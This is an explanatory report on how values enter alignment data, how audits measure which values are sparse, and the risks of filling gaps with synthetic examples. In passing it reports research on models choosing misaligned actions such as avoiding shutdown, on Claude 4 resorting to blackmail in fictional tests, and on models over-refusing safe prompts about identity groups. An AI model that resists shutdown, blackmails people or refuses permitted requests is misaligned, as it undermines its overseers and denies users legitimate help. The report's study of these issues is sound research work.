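# Underrepresented values in alignment data and the risks of filling the gaps with synthetic data

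## How alignment data carry values, and what makes a value underrepresented

A large language model learns to predict text, and developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on alignment data. These data include example answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked, safety examples, and documents about how the assistant should behave. Much of the assistant's moral outlook comes from them, including which considerations it raises when someone asks for advice and which way it leans. Some values appear throughout the data and others hardly at all. A developer who finds such a gap can cheaply have another model write the missing examples, but that model also learned from uneven data.

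Whether the new examples help depends partly on where in training the value went missing and partly on what someone means by calling it underrepresented.

### One prompt through the pipeline

A user might write, "My father can't live alone any more, and I have a job offer abroad. What should I do?" One answer could stress the user's freedom to build their own life, and another could stress the duty of grown children to look after their parents. This section uses that duty as its example of a value.

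In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of web text, which includes plenty of novels, forum threads and sermons about caring for old parents, mixed with everything else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small share of pretraining text can affect AI behavior. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and about 1% of one model's text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations. On questions that offered one aligned action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model trained with the synthetic documents picked it 9% of the time. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

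Many developers add a shorter stage, midtraining, on better or more specialized documents before fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only at this stage. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. OpenAI midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini on the same documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Aligned and misaligned documents still led to different scores on Tice and colleagues' questions, but on average the difference vanished in tests where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's pipeline had no safety training and used only 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these documents, so both results may be right.

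The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. If the examples for family dilemmas all advise users to put their own lives first, the data underrepresents duty to family before anyone has compared two answers. People don't necessarily write these examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used about 10,000 SFT examples, mostly written by people. The figure for Tülu 3, a later open model, is about a million, mostly generated by models, so synthetic data meant to fill a gap is often added to data that is already synthetic.

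Human or machine annotators then compare the candidate set, which is the answers they see for one prompt. If both answers tell the user to take the job, one warmly and one bluntly, an annotator who believes in family duty can only choose between tones. Coverage is the share of candidate sets with at least one answer expressing a given value, and it limits what annotators can contribute, however many there are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, centers on this problem. Even with good coverage, the chosen and rejected answers may differ little in the values they express. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues call the difference in expressed values the value gap, and found that pairs in popular preference datasets often differ only in style or tone.

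### From comparisons to a score

A reward model turns the comparisons into scores, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose "take the job" scores 2 and "stay near your father" scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ that an annotator chooses the job. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator chose the job and 1.31 if the annotator chose to stay near the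 father. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the job, the loss is lowest when the difference is $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$.

That 0.85 is the same whether all 100 people lean mildly toward the job or 70 firmly favor it and 30 firmly oppose it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the relevant assumptions: a single number captures preference, and who the annotator is makes no difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that real choices also violate transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. A label also records which answer won but not why, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, and for values this omission may matter more. If winning answers also tend to be detailed, the reward model can end up rewarding detail everywhere, even where it is irrelevant.

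Finally, preference optimization trains the model to favor the preferred answers, either by reinforcement learning against the reward model or directly on the preference pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers usually keep the model close to its SFT version during this step. In the standard objective, which Lambert sets out, training maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT version. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's SFT probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

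Now suppose that after SFT the job answer has a 99% chance and the duty answer 1%, and that the reward model scores the duty answer one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the duty answer rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, but it still appears only about 7% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would make the duty answer more common, but it would also make the model more likely to learn the reward model's mistakes.

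Training on preference pairs can weaken a value even when the chosen answers express it more than the rejected ones. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The longer write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes a separate DPO run on pairs about harmlessness. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, yet the model became less safe, apparently because even the chosen answers were much less safe than what it already wrote. Reinforcement learning can also add values late in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw gains on dozens of benchmarks.

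### Topic, stance or reasons

To count how often a value appears in a dataset, an auditor has to decide what counts as an instance of it. Suppose a user asks whether to stay and care for their aging parents or move away. One answer says to stay because parents deserve care in return for the care they gave. Another says to stay because nursing homes are expensive. Both answers share a topic (elder care) and a stance (stay), but only the first expresses duty. An audit by topic would count both as instances of duty, along with every answer that says to move away.

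Stance is convenient to label automatically. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers on 11 topics as supporting, neutral or opposing. They acknowledge as a limitation that opposition to immigration on economic grounds gets the same label as opposition on cultural grounds. Value Imprint and other audits of preference datasets sort the text into categories of values instead.

Measuring values by the reasons people give has a different problem, which is that the result depends on when they are asked. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in two collections of human comments. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer 2, a preference dataset. They appeared in 11.5% of the survey answers in PRISM, a multi-country dataset whose participants described in general terms what they wanted from AI. The two datasets also drew on different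 people, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the difference in questions. Still, an auditor who had only the HelpSteer 2 comments would conclude that fairness was nearly absent, while one who had only the PRISM answers would find it slightly more common than safety.

These distinctions seem to matter for training too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up an unethical shortcut. Misaligned behavior in similar test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant took the same action but also explained its ethical reasons, the rate dropped to about 3%. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, documents with opposite stances on AI misbehavior produced similar scores on most of the chat tests, both at or above the score without midtraining. OpenAI tentatively attributes this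 result to the documents' topic rather than their stance.

### Four baselines, four verdicts

A value is underrepresented if it appears in alignment data less often, or in fewer forms, than some baseline requires. The baseline could be an equal share for every value on a list, the share of a population that holds the value, enough varied examples for a model to learn it, or a judgment about which values the model ought to have.

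An invented dataset shows how much these can differ. It has 10,000 preference pairs covering four values, and a single value decides the choice in each pair. A survey has asked users which of the four matters most to them. The example assumes that a model needs 1,000 distinct pairs from at least 100 different situations to learn a value, though nobody knows the real threshold. It also assumes that the developer's written standard puts honesty first and therefore requires it to have the largest share of the pairs.

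| Value | Pairs | Share of data | Share of users | Situations | Too rare according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal freedom | 5,000 | 50% | 40% | 900 | no baseline |
| Honesty | 3,000 | 30% | 30% | 20 | enough varied examples; normative standard |
| Family duty | 1,500 | 15% | 25% | 400 | equal shares; population shares |
| Care for animals | 500 | 5% | 5% | 150 | equal shares; enough varied examples |

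Each baseline yields a different set of underrepresented values. Someone working from population shares would add pairs about family duty but not honesty, and the developer with the written standard would do the reverse.

Giving every value an equal share of the data requires no survey or theory of ethics, and it keeps the most common value from crowding out the rest. But which values then count as underrepresented depends on how the list is divided. If honesty is one of four values and is split into "not lying" and "admitting uncertainty", its combined share rises from 25% to 40%. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its Claude models should behave. That list divides some areas more finely than others, with separate entries for honest feedback on creative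 work and honesty about uncomfortable truths, but only one for religious, spiritual and cultural frameworks.

The case for using population shares as the benchmark is that people who have to live with these systems have some claim to find their own values in them. Comparing the data with a population also exposes gaps that the builders might never notice. For example, *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a multi-country dataset, notes that PRISM includes nine respondents from India, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. But this approach requires deciding which population should count, whether a product's users, a country or everyone alive, and what to accept as evidence of their values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews philosophical doubts about relying on preferences, including that they can rest on misinformation or adapt to constrained circumstances. According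 to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), people asked for truthfulness more than for any other value and then sometimes picked the answers with more errors.

There is also a moral objection to using population shares as the standard, which is that no dataset should mirror every value people hold. Some people believe that their ethnic group should rule over others, and a dataset that mirrored the population would train that belief into a model in proportion to how many people hold it. The objection seems correct, so population shares cannot be a complete standard, but they remain useful as a check. A value may be missing because developers judged it harmful or because nobody on the team held it, and comparing the dataset with the population at least forces someone to find out which. A model can also know a value well without endorsing it, as Anthropic asks in its entry on religious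 frameworks.

Asking for enough varied examples ties the verdict to what a model can learn. Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap of this sort for Claude 4's blackmail in fictional test scenarios. Nearly all the relevant alignment data were chats, with no cases of the model acting through tools, and the model fell back on habits from pretraining. Liu and colleagues ran into a shortage when they tried to assemble 4,000 separate pairs per value from six public preference datasets. They managed it for 49 of the 66 values. The trouble was not the total, since 275,377 pairs bore clearly on at least one value and 66 sets of 4,000 need only 264,000. The pairs clustered on some values and left others short. (Each pair could serve only one value, so a value with close neighbors on the list may look scarcer than it is.)

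Liu and colleagues chose 4,000 to balance the size of each set against the number of values they could keep, so it isn't an estimate of how much data a model needs. That amount depends heavily on the kind of example. Kutasov and colleagues got the same effect from 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to users in ethical difficulty as from 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The criterion applies to cruelty as well as kindness, so it can't be used to decide what to teach.

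A weakness of a normative standard is that somebody has to decide what it says. Liu and colleagues observe that leading companies largely settle such questions in internal discussion, and Li cites work with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose preferred rules for AI differed from the developers'. If a small group writes the standard, it may omit the same values that the data omit, and an audit against it will not detect that they are missing.

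The baselines probably work best together. Developers can use a normative standard to decide which values belong in the data, population data to find values the standard's writers forgot, and learning experiments to determine how many examples each value needs. If none of these are available, they can fall back on giving each value an equal share of the examples.

### Four responses to a gap

Developers can collect more human data, since people bring situations and reasons that a development team would not think of. Community Alignment has 53,988 usable rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, by *PLURAL*'s count, yet it covers only five countries. More annotators also add nothing if none of the candidate responses express the missing value. Pairwise choices don't record the conditions people attach to a preference, such as "not by default, but yes if I ask". *Representational Equality in Cross-country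 Value Simulation* (2026) tested how evenly models reproduce the values of different countries, and found no systematic gain from preference training with either human or AI labels.

Duplicating examples is the easiest response. In the invented dataset, including each pair about animals six times would raise that value's share from 5% to 24%, which is close to equal. Duplication would not help with honesty, where the problem is that 3,000 pairs come from 20 situations.

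Class weighting has much the same effect as copying rare pairs, but it multiplies the loss on each pair instead. A weight of six adds as much to the total loss as six copies do, but in one large update rather than spread over several. Neither method helps if the data contain no examples of a value.

Synthetic upsampling, which raises a value's share by adding generated examples, can work without any existing examples of that value. Liu and colleagues produced 5,000 SFT examples for each of their 66 values, including the 17 that the public pairs could not supply. Qwen-3.6-27B generated 100 areas of conversation per value, wrote user questions for each area, and answered them under an instruction to put that value above everything else. This provides quantity and apparent variety, but the same model had also judged which public pairs expressed each value. If it interprets a value narrowly,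 both the count of existing examples and the new examples will reflect that narrow interpretation. The instruction also favors an absolute version of the value, and few people who believe in family duty think it outweighs every other consideration.

Whichever response a developer chooses may also affect other values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, warn that values are interrelated and that inducing one can change behavior on another. A few thousand new answers in favor of staying with the father could also change what the model tells a user who wants to leave a bad marriage.

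## Which values dataset audits find to be sparse

Before adding examples of a value, a developer needs some evidence that the value is missing. The most direct method is to read the data and count how often each value appears. Few people have done this, and the best-known attempt is *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024). *Value Imprint* found that justice and rights were the rarest of seven categories in all three datasets it examined. The ranking is fairly reliable, but the percentages behind it are much less so.

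### Seven categories, three datasets

To build their categories, Obi and colleagues searched nine journals in philosophy, ethics and technology studies for the phrase "human value", kept 120 of 2,326 articles, assigned each its main value, and grouped the results under seven headings. Five researchers at one American university then labeled 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), a 2022 preference dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two assistant replies. They gave each conversation the single category that seemed dominant. All five first labeled the same 200 conversations, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

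They trained RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often use to classify text, on 80% of these labels and tested it on the rest, where it was right 80% of the time. Then they ran it on three full datasets: HH, with 169,352 pairs; Alpaca GPT-4, an SFT dataset of 52,002 instructions with answers by GPT-4; and WebGPT Comparisons, from which they took 19,578 questions, each with one answer from an OpenAI model that could search the web. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and accepted 84%.

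| Category | HH, labeled by hand | HH, chosen | HH, rejected | Alpaca GPT-4 | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% | 26.45% | 5.67% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% | 66.56% | 78.17% |
| Duty; civility; empathy; well-being | 9.52 + 7.61 + 6.09 + 5.94 = 29.16% | 32.69% | 32.71% | 6.82% | 16.12% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

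(In the third row, the classifier's shares are whatever the other categories leave over.)

The absolute numbers may matter more than the shares. In HH, 1.76% is almost 3,000 pairs, which might be plenty if they are varied, while 0.04% of WebGPT is about eight answers. Obi and colleagues worry more about variety than the count. Their category includes fairness, autonomy, cruelty to animals and restitution for past wrongs, and they doubt that so few examples can cover all of it.

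### What the categories measure

The two largest categories are odd things to call values. A user who asks where to get a flu shot counts as information seeking, and one who asks which branch of the US military is biggest counts as wisdom and knowledge. These labels mostly describe what the user wanted from the conversation. Dropping both categories from the hand-labeled sample leaves 2,099 conversations, of which duty has 29.5% and justice has 203, or 9.7%. Justice is still last, but its share sounds much less alarming than the 3.12% it has when the two categories are included.

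Allowing only one label per conversation probably lowers the count for justice further. When a tenant asks how to contest an unfair eviction, the conversation involves both justice and information seeking, but the annotator has to pick one. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that a single preference often embodies several values. Nearly every user of an assistant is asking for something, so the rule favors information seeking.

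The labels also reflect a conversation's topic more than the stance taken in it. In one example of justice, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" In another conversation, labeled as civility and tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant plays along in the reply that crowdworkers chose. So a higher share for civility would not necessarily mean that a model trained on the dataset learns more of it.

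The list also has no entry for family loyalty, religious devotion or tradition, though its sub-values include courtesy, modesty and craftsmanship. Obi and colleagues say their sources were mainly Western. Human rights and animal rights share a category, so anyone planning to train a model on animal welfare can't use the audit to find out how much material on it the data already contain.

The table shows nearly identical shares for chosen and rejected replies, which may be a result of truncated text rather than crowdworkers' indifference to these values. The two entries in an HH pair share the whole conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier received only the first 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. Whenever the last reply began after that point, the classifier got the same text twice and had to give the same label twice. The similar shares are therefore weak evidence of whether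 training on HH would push a model toward or away from these values. For WebGPT, the audit used only one of the two answers to each question, so it can't compare chosen and rejected answers.

### Correcting for classifier errors

When a category is rare, a small error rate can distort its measured share badly. Let $p$ be the true share of justice, $s$ the detection rate (how often the classifier flags a conversation that really is about justice) and $f$ the false positive rate (how often it flags one that isn't). The measured share is

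$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

If the classifier detects 88% of justice conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the measured 1.76% for HH implies a true share of $(0.0176-0.01)/(0.88-0.01) \approx 0.0087$, or about 0.9%. In 100,000 conversations, about 874 would concern justice. The classifier would catch 769 of them and wrongly flag 991 of the remaining 99,126. More than half of the conversations it flagged would therefore be about something else, and the measured share would be double the true one.

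Both rates are assumptions. The classifier's F1 score for justice, 0.883, suggests the 88%, but F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged items that are correct. If the detection rate on the test conversations was 88%, an F1 of 0.883 would imply a false positive rate of about 0.4%, and the corrected share for HH would be about 1.6%. With no false positives, it would be 2%. These estimates are imprecise because the test set held only about 40 justice conversations. The check of 500 labels does little to confirm the rates. At a share of 1.76%, about nine of the 500 would carry the justice label, and the classifier could get all nine wrong and still score 84%.

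Hand labeling put justice at 3.12% of HH, but the classifier reports 1.76%, and these corrections widen the gap. For a random sample of 6,501, the margin of error is only about 0.4 percentage points. If the true share is 3.12%, the classifier is missing at least 44% of the justice conversations, which is hard to reconcile with its F1 score. Either the hand-labeled sample was not typical of HH or the classifier did much worse outside it. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to a little over 3%.

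For the other two datasets, a 1% false positive rate is impossible, since the classifier flagged far fewer than 1% of the texts in total. But it may have missed cases. It learned to identify justice from chats in which people often tried to provoke the assistant, so it may not recognize the value in a calm explanation of, say, voting rights law.

### Audits that allow several values per answer

Arora and colleagues avoided some of these problems when they prepared data for their experiments on inducing values. They pooled HH with three other preference datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2) and had a language model list, in its own words, every value each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, they then kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it. Three people checked 100 examples per value.

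| Value | Pairs | Value is in the chosen answer | Labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% | 38% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% | 84% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 51% | 69% |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 49% | 77% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 52% | 79% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% | 97% |
| Violence | 637 | 36% | 99% |

Justice again ranks near the bottom, above only discretion, deception and violence among the 15. This gives *Value Imprint* some independent support, because the method is different and so is most of the data. But *Value Imprint* counts fairness as part of justice, while here the two are separate. Combined, they would have up to 16,008 pairs (fewer if some pairs count toward both) and rank fourth, so whether justice is rare depends partly on whether it includes fairness.

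The top of the ranking is uncertain too. People confirmed only 38% of the empathy labels, perhaps because they expect any assistant to sound caring and don't notice it as a value. Scaling each count by its confirmation rate lowers empathy to about 25,000 pairs and moves honesty ahead of it, at about 26,000.

The middle column gives figures that *Value Imprint* could not supply. For the 13 values other than deception and violence, the answer that expressed the value was the chosen one between 45% and 52% of the time. These rates are close to chance, which fits the small value gaps that Bhatia and colleagues reported. Wrong labels pull the rates toward 50%, so the real preferences may be somewhat stronger. But the honesty labels were fairly accurate, and the answer expressing honesty was rejected slightly more often than it was chosen. On these figures, the data barely teach honesty, though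 a developer might assume otherwise after seeing that 31,483 pairs differ on it.

Arora and colleagues chose the 15 values by hand from those with at least 500 examples, so the table omits the rarest values. It also omits pairs in which both answers express a value.

The 17 values for which Liu and colleagues could not find enough pairs were scarce even when the search added WildFeedback and Community Alignment to the same four datasets. Their list comes from Anthropic's constitution, so the public data is short on values that one leading developer says it wants. Anthropic also has its own data, which is not part of this public data.

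Some datasets include ratings, which make values easier to count but limit the count to what the raters scored. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *MAPES* (2026), which trains a separate expert for each of these, assigned every pair to the value on which the chosen answer outscored the rejected one by the most. Of 37,663 pairs, helpfulness got 14,169, honesty 11,393, instruction-following 6,352 and truthfulness 5,749. Part of the imbalance comes from the procedure, which broke ties in a fixed order starting with helpfulness and honesty. *MAPES* then balanced the data by cutting every value to the size of the smallest, which discarded more than a third of the training pairs. That loss is tolerable with four values of similar size, but including a value as rare as justice would leave almost no data.

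Researchers can also examine the reward model to find out what training on a dataset rewards. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features in HH texts, including harmlessness, eloquence and respect for privacy. They then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score, holding the others fixed. Before the reward model was trained on HH, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale running from about −8.5 to 6.2. Training on HH therefore pushes the reward model firmly towards harmlessness, which a tally by topic would not reveal.

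The reward model still disagreed with the crowdworkers on 26% of the pairs. An earlier version, trained without HH, had also disagreed with them on most of those pairs. Where both versions disagreed with the crowdworkers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the crowdworkers only 34% of the time. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noise in the human choices.

### Safety datasets

Good examples of harmlessness are sparse in HH, even though over a quarter of the dataset is meant to teach it. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had picked as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, the assistant was harmless only because it had failed, for example by repeating the question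 or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had picked them because the alternative was worse.

If the sample is typical, about 5,000 of the 42,000 conversations show an assistant declining for a good reason. Each conversation was labeled only once, so it is unknown how well a second reader would have agreed. A value can thus be abundant in number but underrepresented in form. Coverage is also a problem, because in many pairs both candidates were bad.

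The instructions probably contributed. Anthropic deliberately gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm, hoping for more varied attacks on the model. The resulting prompts ranged from violent crime to what someone might spell in alphabet soup, and all of them count equally in training.

HH also associates some groups of people with harm. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the part about harmlessness, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the part about helpfulness. Chehbouni and colleagues tested whether this matters by training three small, older models. GPT-2 Large refused 34% of safe prompts when trained on all of HH, and 23% when trained without the conversations whose prompts mentioned any of 50 identity terms. The version trained on all of HH refused 92% of safe questions about discrimination that named African Americans, and 20% of those that used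 the word "older". Removing the conversations did not help a second model, Pythia, whose refusals of safe prompts went from 16% to 17%. So the skew in the data seems to explain some of the excess refusals, but not all of them in every model.

Coverage is even thinner outside English. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They treated each language within a dataset as a separate item, because a collection can be described as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples when its share for one language is a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by a single person. The audit covered six kinds of harm: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. It found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili.

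The shortage doesn't depend only on how much text a language has. Swahili did better than Hausa on most other measures but was equally empty on these two. Poor quality isn't inevitable either. One project put both languages through the same translation process. The Swahili text easily passed the project's own quality threshold, but part of the Hausa text fell below it, so the project's makers could have known which part needed more work.

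Although self-harm is a kind of harm and not a value, answers about it are where a model would most need examples of care for someone in danger. Several of the datasets that Onuoha and colleagues audited are for testing models, not training them, so developers may fail to notice a problem if those datasets have gaps. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) reports that earlier multilingual tests either left out Albanian or used automatic translations of English prompts, which miss local kinds of harm. It supplies 2,951 Albanian prompts covering 11 kinds of harm.

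*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review of open safety datasets, found that most came from academia and that developers used only a small fraction of them when reporting on new models.

### What the data were supposed to contain

Auditing is harder because the people who build alignment methods mostly don't write down which values they meant to include. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They report that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, also reports missing definitions.

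The exact percentages may be unreliable. Two readers judged each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they were here, but disagreement on a quarter of the papers is still a lot for such a basic question. The sample was also likely to include many papers that equate values with preferences, because Smart and colleagues found their papers by following citations to four well-known works closely tied to learning from human preferences, one of which introduced HH.

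Auditors would have the same difficulty even if the true figure were 60% rather than 79%. Without a statement of what a dataset was meant to contain, they have to use their own list of values, and these lists differ. Obi and colleagues took theirs from philosophy journals, Arora and colleagues from a model's free descriptions, and Liu and colleagues from a company's constitution.

### Newer data and the leading laboratories

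All three datasets in *Value Imprint* date from 2023 or earlier. In an article in The Next Web (2025), the researchers describe them as datasets used by leading US AI companies. Two of them came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't show that either company still trains on them. HH remains in use in open research. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on it, and Arora's and Liu's teams both searched it, among other sources.

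Newer open datasets partly recycle older ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines five popular preference datasets, one of which pools 272,898 pairs from more than seven earlier collections, including UltraFeedback. If a value is underrepresented in UltraFeedback, it may also be somewhat underrepresented in the pooled dataset. The study also notes that GPT-4 sometimes gave the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback the same score, making the choice between them arbitrary. HelpSteer2 has human ratings, but they cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, none of which is closely related to justice.

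*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares many open preference datasets by how well reward models trained on each one score on benchmarks. The datasets include the mixtures used to train the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and two sets of votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. None of the value counts by Obi, Arora or Liu and their colleagues includes these mixtures or votes. Counting the values in them would not be hard, since the data are public and a language model can do most of the labeling.

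Outsiders can't count how often each value appears in the leading laboratories' current alignment data. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the values they aim for, in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and describe some of their training methods. Neither document gives the share of training examples devoted to each value. Kutasov and colleagues' remark that Claude 4's alignment data were nearly all chats describes only the format of the examples. The laboratories may have fixed the shortage of examples about justice found in the old open datasets, or reproduced it on a much larger scale with synthetic data. They could settle the question by running an audit like Arora and colleagues' on their own data and publishing the results.

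## What surveys find that people prefer and models say

An audit can show that a value is rare in a dataset, but not how many people want to see it in answers. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday questions, and gave the same questions to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely, while the models' answers mostly leaned the same way.

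### How the survey compared people with models

The survey used two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security above all) to self-expression values (such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions). A duty to care for an aging father would fall toward the traditional end of the first scale.

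The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's adults on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 ordinary requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom," each with four short answers. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The other three came from the same model when it was instructed to reflect different values, and the researchers picked one for each end of a scale and one balanced answer. About 42 of the prompts used the Inglehart-Welzel scales, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

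Zhang and colleagues scored each survey answer 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's scores on each scale. Someone who picked two traditional answers, one balanced answer and one secular-rational answer would score $(0+0+0.5+1)/4 = 0.375$. The models wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4o scored each one by comparing it with the balanced answer from the survey. On answers the researchers had labeled themselves, GPT-4o's scores matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the scale and the language.

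In all five countries, people's scores centered near "balanced" and spread into every combination of the two scales. The countries had similar scores, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores shifted toward traditional and survival values.

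To measure the mismatch, the researchers took the lowest score that any model got on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.55 and 0.60, a person with 0.70 and 0.65 would count as matched, but a person with 0.90 and 0.50 would not. By this measure, the models' English answers matched 41% of human preference scores.

The figure describes people's average positions, not the share of questions on which a model gave the answer they wanted. It can overstate the match, because a single outlying model can enlarge the matched region and the two minimums can come from different models. But someone who narrowly misses on one scale counts as unmatched, just like someone at the opposite corner.

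### How much of the gap is real

The 41% excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which people chose 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If people had no preference among the four answers, they would choose it 25% of the time. So one could object that the figure omits the choices in which people were happy with what models already write.

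The researchers excluded choices of the default answer because it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave people two options at that end and only one at the other. That seems fair, and people may also have liked the default answer because it read more naturally than three answers written to display a value. When the researchers put these choices back, scores shifted toward self-expression, though many people in each country still scored on the survival side. Scores on the traditional scale stayed balanced. The evidence of unmet demand is therefore somewhat stronger for traditional values than for survival values.

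Chance also complicates the results. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two scales, or seven per scale if the prompts divided evenly. After the default choices drop out, about 2.7 remain per scale. If everyone picked at random among the three curated answers, a single choice would have a standard deviation of 0.41, and an average of 2.7 choices would have one of $0.41/\sqrt{2.7} \approx 0.25$. Even if nobody had a preference, then, scores would center on "balanced" and spread widely, which is roughly the pattern the survey found.

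Each model's score averages its answers to all the prompts, about 21 per scale, so even random answers would give a standard deviation of only about 0.09. Each person's score averages only a few choices, and this difference explains some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models. But averaging can't explain why the models' scores fall on one side of "balanced", and that lean matters more for alignment data than the 41% does.

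### The gap appears before anyone chooses

Candidate sets usually consist of answers sampled independently from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues found that, with four answers to each of their survey prompts, an average of only 15% of sets across the models had at least one traditional answer, and 30% had at least one survival-oriented answer. An annotator with traditional values could therefore express them on only about 15 of every 100 prompts.

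If the four answers are independent draws and all prompts are alike, the chance $q$ that any one answer is traditional follows from the chance that all four are not:

$$1-(1-q)^4 = 0.15, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1-0.85^{1/4} \approx 0.04$$

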